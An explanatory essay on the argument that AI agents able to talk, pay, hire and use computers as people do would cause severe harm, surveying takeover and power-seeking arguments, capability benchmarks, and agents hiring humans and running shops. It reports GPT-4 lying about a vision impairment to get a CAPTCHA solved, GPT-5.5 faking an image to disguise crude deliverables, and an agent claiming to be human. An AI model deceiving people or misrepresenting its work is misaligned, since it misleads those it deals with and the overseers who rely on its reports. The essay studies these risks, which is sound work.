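# The argument that AI able to act in the world as people do would cause severe harm

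## The claim and the terms it depends on

The claim is that if a general-purpose AI system can talk, trade, hire, use computers and direct machines as people do, it would probably do serious harm to some or most people. The harm might come from a machine that pursues its own aims or from people who use the machine as a tool, or it might happen without anyone intending it. Because the claim is conditional, a person can accept it and still doubt that anyone will ever build such a system.

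The worry is older than the computer. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, describes a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler on the front page of *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler thought that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were "creating our own successors" and would in the course of ages become the inferior race. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951), Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried more about machines' purposes than their power. He warned in *Science* in 1960 that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want.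 In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses "general-purpose AI" for software that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. This definition is broad enough to include image generators and AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structure of biological molecules. The claim requires a more general system, one that can do most kinds of mental work without anyone building it for each kind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality from 0 to 5, and the system in the claim would be at level 4, which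 covers systems that work successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains.

The claim also depends on the word "system". Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A model cannot make a payment by itself. Whoever assembles the system decides which accounts, programs and devices it can reach.

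An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of agents from the computer science literature and found that they commonly describe an agent as acting without step-by-step direction, changing its environment and working towards a goal. These definitions do not require an agent to have beliefs or desires like a person's. A robot can cross a room towards a target without believing anything about the room. A machine's "aims" in this sense are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, whether or not it feels anything.

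"Interact as people do" is the vaguest phrase in the claim, and it has at least three readings. It could mean passing for a person, as in the test Turing proposed in 1950, where a judge tries to tell machine from human by text conversation. It could mean having a body that walks and lifts. Or it could mean doing what a person could do from a computer, such as conversing, making payments, hiring, writing and running software, and giving orders to people and machines. The argument depends on this remote-worker reading, which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, also uses when he asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity.

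An AI need not pass for a person to act in the world as people do. An agent that says in every email that it is software can still hire a courier, while a program that fools a judge for five minutes may have no means of sending a payment. Nor does an AI need a body, since anybody with money and a computer can get others to do physical work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scoring of efficacy, their term for how much an agent can change its surroundings, gives this some support. They combine the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in, which can be simulated, mediated (it affects the world only through human intermediaries) or physical. An agent with comprehensive control that works only through people scores 4 out of 5, the same as an agent with intermediate control over physical objects. They offer these scores as heuristics, though, and the categories don't fit bank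 transfers very well, even though such actions are central to the claim. A transfer isn't clearly "mediated", because it needs no human to interpret it, or "physical", because it involves no handling of objects.

Severe harm here means death, serious injury, ruin or lasting loss of freedom, and a claim about it is incomplete without the number of people affected. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of philosophical arguments for AI risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss only catastrophe, which they define as globally devastating harm or threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. They mention that self-driving cars have already killed pedestrians and class those deaths as tragic but not catastrophic. Under the definition used here, each of those deaths is severe harm to one person.

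"Probably" means a chance above one half, given that the system has the powers described. The claim also needs a time period, because a small yearly risk adds up over a century.

### The four premises

The argument from human-like powers to harm runs through four premises:

1. Access: the system can use the channels, the routes by which it changes something outside its own computer, such as speech, money, software or robots.
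2. Ability: it uses them well enough to have large effects, including against people who resist.
3. Direction: it pursues harmful ends, or people put it to such ends.
4. Failure to stop: nobody halts it in time.

If all four hold, the system does severe harm. This four-part version is a reconstruction, and other writers divide the argument differently. Hawthorne and his co-authors, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, need only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes five claims, but the fifth, that work on the problem is tractable and neglected, is about what to do, not whether harm will come. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) keeps its ten arguments separate. The four-part version allows for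 misuse and for harm well short of extinction, and it gives a critic four distinct places to disagree.

The "if" part of the claim already largely covers access and ability. The objection that no present system can run a business shows that the claim does not yet apply, but not that it is false. The argument depends mostly on direction and failure to stop.

Direction covers two cases. In one, people with bad intentions use a system that works as designed. In the other, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the systemic category shows where the premise is too narrow. Harm that spreads through the economy or through people's habits of mind may occur without anyone aiming to cause it. In gradual disempowerment, for example, people lose influence step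 by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any attack. To cover such cases, the premise needs to be only that the system's actions tend towards harm, whatever its aim.

The premise requires a failure to stop, which is easy to confuse with loss of control but is a much weaker condition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether people passively ceded that control or the systems actively undermined it. If an agent empties a thousand savings accounts on a Sunday and its owner switches it off on Monday, a thousand people may face ruin even though nobody has permanently lost control of the agent.

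### Two arguments from philosophy

Bales and colleagues separate two arguments that are often conflated, one from power-seeking and one from rapid self-improvement. They break the power-seeking argument into four questions. Why might AI systems seek power? The main reason is that resources and continued operation help with very different goals, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence. Why might they get it? They might be more skilled than people, they might be more numerous, since software is easy to copy, or people might hand power to them, as a military might hand over its drones. Why would that end in catastrophe? Humans and machines might compete for the same resources. Why would anyone deploy such a system? Some people will not take the danger seriously, companies and governments compete, and a system may appear safe during development and become dangerous only afterwards.

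The self-improvement argument, which Bales and colleagues call the Singularity Hypothesis, is about AI's abilities. In the philosopher David Chalmers's version, human-level AI soon leads to AI that surpasses most humans, which soon leads to AI far above the human level, which most writers call superintelligence. The argument relies on a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Design capacity C at time t equals a constant a times intelligence I at that time, or C(t) = a · I(t). Bales and colleagues object that the equation makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied. If systems can only be ranked from less to more intelligent, "ten per cent more intelligent" has no meaning. Even if the phrase does have a meaning, each gain in intelligence may bring a smaller gain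 in design capacity than the last. They do not think this defeats the argument, because proportionality need hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, and the process could be slow, involving years of trial and error.

The two arguments can be combined. A power-seeking system might improve itself in order to gain power, or a cycle of improvement that humans began might produce a misaligned superintelligence. But the claim about human-like interaction does not need the second argument, because it concerns only what follows if systems can do what people do. Self-improvement would raise the stakes. The claim also covers malicious misuse, which Bales and colleagues set aside in their survey. They say both arguments should be read as aiming at plausibility "rather than very high probability or proof", and they call the questions unsettled.

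### Could or would, some or everyone

Much disagreement about the claim arises because people switch, without saying so, between "could" and "would probably", or between one system and many. "Could" requires only one credible route from the powers to the harm, while "would probably" requires that AI often be directed towards harm and that safeguards usually fail. Assuming a single system has the necessary access and ability, the chance that it causes harm by this route is the chance that it is directed towards harm multiplied by the chance that nobody then stops it in time. If those two chances are equal, each has to exceed about 71 per cent before harm becomes more likely than not. If each is one half, the chance of harm is one in four, which is alarming but well below what "would probably" requires.

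That calculation is for one system, and the world may contain millions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a million agents independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of severely harming somebody in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. With ten thousand agents, it is about 10 per cent. Independence is doubtful, however, because copies of one model share its flaws. Shared flaws raise both the chance that no agent causes severe harm in a given year and the chance that many do.

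Once AI systems able to act in the world as people do are common, saying that they would probably harm some people is a fairly weak claim, since the same is true of cars. The claim is more interesting if it means harm beyond what people already accept from other technologies, either in the number of people harmed or in the kind of harm.

Severe harm to "most people" is much harder to establish, because either one channel of harm has to reach billions of individuals or the systems have to control something that billions depend on. Ruin or loss of freedom could spread that far without anyone being killed. Harm to "everyone" is harder still to establish, and it usually means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One way such a catastrophe could happen is takeover, in which AI systems gain control of humanity's future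 against people's will.

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents about the strongest version of the claim that anyone defends. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous. It concludes that with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. But this argument concerns AI far more capable than AI that can act in the world as people do. A reader could accept every step and still think that an agent with the skills of an ordinary office worker would harm only a few people. Even a convincing rebuttal of MIRI's argument would not refute the weaker claim that such an agent would severely harm some people.

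### Four test cases

A chess engine, a chatbot with millions of users, an agent with a bank account and a factory robot show which systems the definitions cover. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four real systems similar to these from 0 to 5 on each dimension. One dimension, goal complexity, measures how well a system can break a goal into parts and balance them.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
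|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A chess engine is the clearest example of a system the claim excludes. It plays better than any human and, like AlphaGo, chooses its moves without help, but it can affect only the game. AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude with tools, so a system can be both autonomous and highly skilled and still fall outside the claim.

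A chatbot is a borderline case. It may be general-purpose, but it can only communicate, and a person has to act on what it writes. But it reaches many people. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people a week on 2025 user numbers, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. They also say there is no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem. The figure measures how many users are vulnerable, and even a slight effect on them could add up. A chatbot therefore falls short of the remote-worker standard but might still do severe harm, so the claim describes one of several ways AI could cause such harm.

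The same model becomes a central case once it has a bank account and the tools to use it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. Both could use the same underlying model and differ only in access. An agent with that access can pay, hire and instruct people, so whether it does harm depends on how well it performs, what goals it pursues, and whether a spending limit or an alert bank stops it first.

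Unlike the chatbot, the factory robot has a body and can crush a worker, but it still falls outside the claim if it repeats one task and can't negotiate or buy anything. The Waymo car is a more sophisticated example of the same kind, with the highest efficacy score of the four systems but a generality of only 2. However, Bengio and colleagues count robot-control models such as Gemini Robotics as general-purpose AI, and a robot arm controlled by a general-purpose agent gives that agent another way to act.

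## How far machines can act as people do

A developer can give a model a bank account in an afternoon, but the model may still be too incompetent to do much with the money. So whether any AI could act in the world as people do, as the argument supposes, depends mostly on its competence. Some critics argue that no machine will ever be competent enough, and several research groups have tried to measure how competent current systems are.

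### The case for impossibility

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most detailed argument that AI can never act in the world as people do. They argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and their second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. A contributor to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* chose the book after looking for the best book-length case against world-ending AI.

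Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith therefore argue that no amount of computing power will reproduce what a system does if nobody can obtain an adequate model of it. Human intelligence, in their view, comes from a living body in a natural and social environment, and mathematics can capture such a system only in part. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare the result of such partial modelling to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. They had used conversation as an early test case in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), arguing that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, though one might manage it in highly restricted contexts.

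*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) relies mainly on a property called ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one long run gives the same average as many parallel runs. The paper's example of a process without this property is a gamble from Ole Peters, which multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. Across all players, wealth grows by an average of 5 per cent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake is worth over $13,000 on average, but a typical player has about 50 cents left.

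Machine learning also relies on averages. Training adjusts a model until its average error on a set of examples is small, but a low average error predicts future performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases from new distributions, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

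A common reply to the claim that machines can't act as people do is that brains are physical and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. Some defenders of this claim answer that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to copy a brain, but a machine could match a person's work without copying the person. A more serious difficulty is that machines might still succeed even if nothing guarantees that they will. The same defenders accept that human brains respond well to non-ergodic events without any mathematical model of them. They would presumably say that a trained network, unlike a brain, is only a model fitted to past samples. But only testing can show how well such a model handles events outside those samples.

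They predict that machines will fail on fresh, withheld material that developers cannot optimise for. This can be tested, and sustained success on such material would count heavily against their argument. Smith set a stricter condition in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), where he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, respond to impossibility claims in general by pointing out that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. That is a reason to be cautious about such claims, but it doesn't identify a mistake in this one.

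This argument is against the premise that AI could act in the world as people do. In the 2023 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also reject the premise about direction because they hold that machines will never have a will, but the claim as defined here doesn't require one.

### Bodies and world models

A related objection is that intelligence needs a body. From the 1970s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human expertise depends on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar point about "practical intelligence", which works below the level of consciousness and for which, they say, nobody could ever supply suitable training data. This objection also disputes what machines can do. It is strongest for work such as plumbing and nursing, and weaker for the remote-worker reading, where the employer receives only files, messages and payments.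 A system without a body would refute the objection for that reading if it did spatial work such as architecture to a professional standard.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack a usable model of how the world works and cannot plan properly. His paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) proposes a different design that learns to predict the consequences of actions. He has also argued that language models' errors accumulate. If each step has a chance e of making the answer unacceptable, and nothing corrects the error later, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

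LeCun's objection is about what language models can do, and he expects other designs to get further. It therefore affects when and how machines will come to act as people do. A language model that reliably finished long, unfamiliar jobs would refute the practical part of his objection. But today's agents also learn by trial and error and work with images and tools, so LeCun could reply that they are no longer the systems he had in mind.

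Even a successful objection of this kind would mean only that the claim never applies, not that it is false.

### Conversation

The easiest sense of "interact as people do" to test is passing for a person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

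In a Turing test, interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. They would have chosen it 50 per cent of the time by guessing, so they did worse than chance at identifying the person. Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama 3.1 to 38 per cent. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that the interrogators were not choosing at random.

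The median game had only eight messages, and in 61 per cent of games the interrogator made small talk. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert judges or money at stake might make the test harder. Landgrebe and Smith could keep their thesis by calling five minutes of chat a restricted context. Still, plenty of business with strangers takes less than five minutes, and an agent would need no longer to order a part or book a courier. Persuasion trials test whether a machine can also change people's minds.

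### Long tasks with clear answers

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known measure of how well AI does technical work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times skilled professionals on most of them. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

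p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean it can run unsupervised for 12 hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. These figures count against the strong form of LeCun's error argument. The last horizon is 1,440 times the first, so if the number of steps grows with the length of the task, either the uncorrected error rate per step must have fallen by a similar factor or agents must have learned to correct themselves.

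The recent values are very imprecise, though. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it passes, and its February 2026 progress report described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. With so few failures, very different curves fit the results about equally well. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that spring, recent models' horizons dropped by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

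Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. He cites The Information rather than METR, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

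METR also gave models tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Office software

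XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test agents on ordinary computer work. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must follow a PDF tutorial, pull the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, find an employee's details in an earlier report and ask the user about an inconsistency. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task.

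The benchmark has two easily confused scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, defines the partial score as the average credit an agent earns per task, expressed as a percentage, and the full-completion score as the percentage of tasks on which it earns full credit. The best agent in the original evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent and completed 20.6 per cent of tasks in full. The same model scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier test with much shorter tasks.

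The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. They spent under 7 per cent of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes, and the rate of full completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows. This looks a lot like the pattern LeCun describes. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent a step, an agent would have about a 20 per cent chance of getting through 318 steps without a mistake, and 318 is the average number of actions Opus 4.7 took. The match may be a coincidence, since real errors are not independent and can be repaired.

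Newer results are hard to compare with these. The *RSIAgent* experiments used an 82-task subset, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let agents type commands as well as operate the screen. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model sets a new standard in computer use. On the leaderboard for a different benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 per cent of 122 professional tasks and Astra passed 42.6 per cent. Those tasks are public, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

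### Paid freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* is the closest thing to a direct test of the remote-worker reading. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected finished projects from freelancers and kept 240, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare an agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

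When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7 per cent. One agent submitted an eight-second video for a project that called for eight minutes.

By the middle of 2026 the top score had risen to 15.8 per cent, about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. These results predate GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. The early agents could spend at most $30 on each task, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, whereas Fable 5 had $150 and worked with a second agent that criticised its drafts. An employer could pay for the same set-up,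 so that part of the rise is still a real gain in what the technology can do.

The results don't fully support either side of the impossibility debate. Most of the projects are private and none of the briefs is searchable, so they come fairly close to the withheld material on which Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail. Machines fail on most of the projects, but the failures are becoming rarer. The embodiment objection fits the early results, in which agents struggled with architecture and game development and did better at sound effects, logos and reports. But newer models, still without bodies, drew visibly more accurate floor plans.

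### Why good test scores and bad work coexist

Some test scores are wrong. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. OpenAI examined 138 of its problems and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which inflates their scores. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and uses some private commercial code, leading models scored roughly 23 per cent when it was released, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

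Even a perfectly accurate test could be a poor guide to how well an AI would do a job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a new hire could follow and answers that a program can check. In a job, an experienced employee knows things about the project that nobody has written down, and much of the work involves other people whose goals change. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically. Developers can also train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

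Agents are also poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated evaluator for its freelance projects, and it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's submissions, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch this.

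Outside programming, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. On the freelance projects, agents were no less likely to succeed at work that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they cannot playtest a real-time game. So a horizon of a working week in software does not mean that a model can replace a person for a week.

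### Which parts of the condition hold

How reliable a system has to be depends on what it is for. An assistant that completes only one expense claim in five is of little use to an employer, but a program that succeeds on one target in five would be very useful to a fraudster if it cost almost nothing to run. Ten independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each give about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at the same task are often not independent, however. METR found that on tasks of around two hours GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeating a failed attempt often gains nothing. Trying many different targets helps more.

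Current systems already meet two parts of the condition. They can pass for a person in a short text conversation, and they can write and run software when the goal is clear and someone can check the result. They partly meet two more, since they can finish some long workflows in ordinary office programs and can complete about one in six freelance projects to a standard a client would accept.

Current AI systems do not yet have the judgment that open-ended work requires. Their ability to deal with clients and colleagues over weeks or months is largely unmeasured, because the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve client contact or teamwork. None of these tests measures skill at trading, hiring people or directing machines either, although *OSWorld 2.0* includes mock banking sites. On this evidence, no AI agent can yet act in the world as a capable remote worker does, across most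 kinds of work and without supervision. But existing systems have enough of that worker's abilities that some of the harms in the claim could occur before such an agent exists.

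## How a system without a body can reach the physical world

An AI that works like a remote employee still needs a person or machine to move objects for it. Munkittrick (2011) based an objection on this in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, an article for the magazine Discover. He was answering a blogger who had warned that an advanced AI might remove the atmosphere, and he asked how it would do that. He wrote that every argument for danger presumes that AI can act on the world beyond computers, and that in practice it will not be able to.

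His example was Skynet, the military AI in the *Terminator* films. It can attack humanity only because people connect it to nuclear weapons and a fleet of armed robots as soon as they switch it on. It would have stayed trapped on a closed network. He thought that even an AI that spread to every other computer could not control physical things. He also didn't believe that scientists would be tricked by a machine they had helped to program. Even if a few people were tricked, the AI would still lack an economy that runs without human workers. An AI that launched all the nuclear missiles would destroy the infrastructure that powers it. He allowed that an AI might disrupt communications, but saw no reason to worry until robots do all the work.

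Munkittrick claims that AI will have no access to the physical world, that nobody will willingly help it, and that no economy can run without people. The third claim matters mainly to whether AI could cause human extinction. A system that ruins or injures only some people can still use the existing economy, in which strangers deliver parcels and paint walls for anyone who pays.

### Acting through other people

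Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that an AI that can reach users or the internet can pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask for their help. Its helpers need not be the scientists who built it, so it doesn't much matter how hard those scientists are to fool. People sometimes take a machine's side without being asked. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although Yudkowsky and Soares say it had not been trying to win supporters. They also mention hundreds of people who turned up for a Halloween parade that existed only in text a language model had written.

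Proponents of the argument compare an AI without a body to crime bosses who ran their gangs from prison. Dictators are similar, since they rarely handle weapons themselves. These examples show that a person can do enormous harm by giving orders, but none of these people started with only a phone line. A jailed boss has lieutenants who have known him for years, a reputation for punishing betrayal, and allies who can carry out his threats. A dictator has soldiers who obey partly because each expects the others to obey. A newly started AI agent has none of these. If a worker it hires takes its money and does nothing, it can complain to the platform or leave a bad review.

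On the other hand, a boss's men know that they work for a criminal, whereas a person paid $25 to photograph a building may not know who wants the picture or why. An agent can also make thousands of such requests at once, and it doesn't need loyalty from anyone who answers. But unwitting helpers will do only jobs that look innocent. To cause serious harm this way, an agent would have to divide a plan into such jobs, hide the whole plan from the people doing them, and put the results together over days or weeks. Current agents are bad at such long projects.

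### Hiring strangers

The best-known early case appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Researchers from the group that later became METR were testing the model when it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Retellings often leave out that a researcher operated the site for GPT-4, which could not browse the web by itself.

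Three years later, agents no longer need a researcher at the keyboard. RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets a program search for workers, post a task and pay on completion. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called it "probably just a gimmick", and some early offers support that view, such as $100 to hold a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Others were for ordinary errands, like collecting a registered package from a post office. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

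The market is smaller than its publicity suggests. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports 303 public listings collected on 20 February, with a total of 12,049 places for workers. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads probably counts places, so that one request for 500 people to follow a social media account counts 500 times. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but having a profile doesn't mean a person will turn up when an agent asks.

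Still, the 303 listings drew 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 each, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Completed work is harder to find. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no worker. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

It is also unclear how often the employer is an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the listings, about a third, to connections meant for software, but people can use those connections too, and an AI can post through the ordinary website. The platform labelled the requester "human" on all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for an AI. YeckehZaare (2026) examined a larger set of listings from 31 May in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Of the 779 that advertised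 a real task, 676 had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779. Two rival sites were almost empty.

In the same listings, 48.5 per cent of the tasks required physical action, and 37.1 per cent called for a photograph as proof. An agent that can read images can therefore commission a job in a place it cannot visit, check the photograph to see whether the work was done, and release the payment without a person involved on the hiring side.

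Some of this market is already harmful. Mehta and Deshkumar found people for hire to create fraudulent accounts, impersonate others, scout locations and help get past security checks. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The clearest evidence was of malicious people using the automated connections. There was only suggestive evidence of agents acting beyond their owners' wishes, such as a coding assistant's account that posted parts of its own work. Screening rules would miss an errand that looks harmless on its own.

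An AI agent that hires people gains their physical abilities only for jobs that a stranger will accept, and the stranger can ask questions, walk away or call the police. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis of these services, slightly overstates the agent's reach when it argues that the agent gains every physical ability those people have, including driving cars and confronting others face to face.

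### Running a shop

Tests with small businesses require an agent to manage money, suppliers and staff together over months. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent lost money, said it was a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models and better tools, it found goods reliably and set profitable prices, and by December 2025 the project had expanded to New York and London.

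People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves throughout. Claudius couldn't make payments, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. It was also easy to mislead. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

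Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that test, then gave an agent far more access. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and found staff. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. The News' *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco* notes that Luna also interviewed job applicants, some of whom reportedly did not realise they were talking to an AI.

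In August 2026 the agent dismissed a worker for the first time, someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out. By then the shop had made sales but no profit, although its owners had set profit as the goal.

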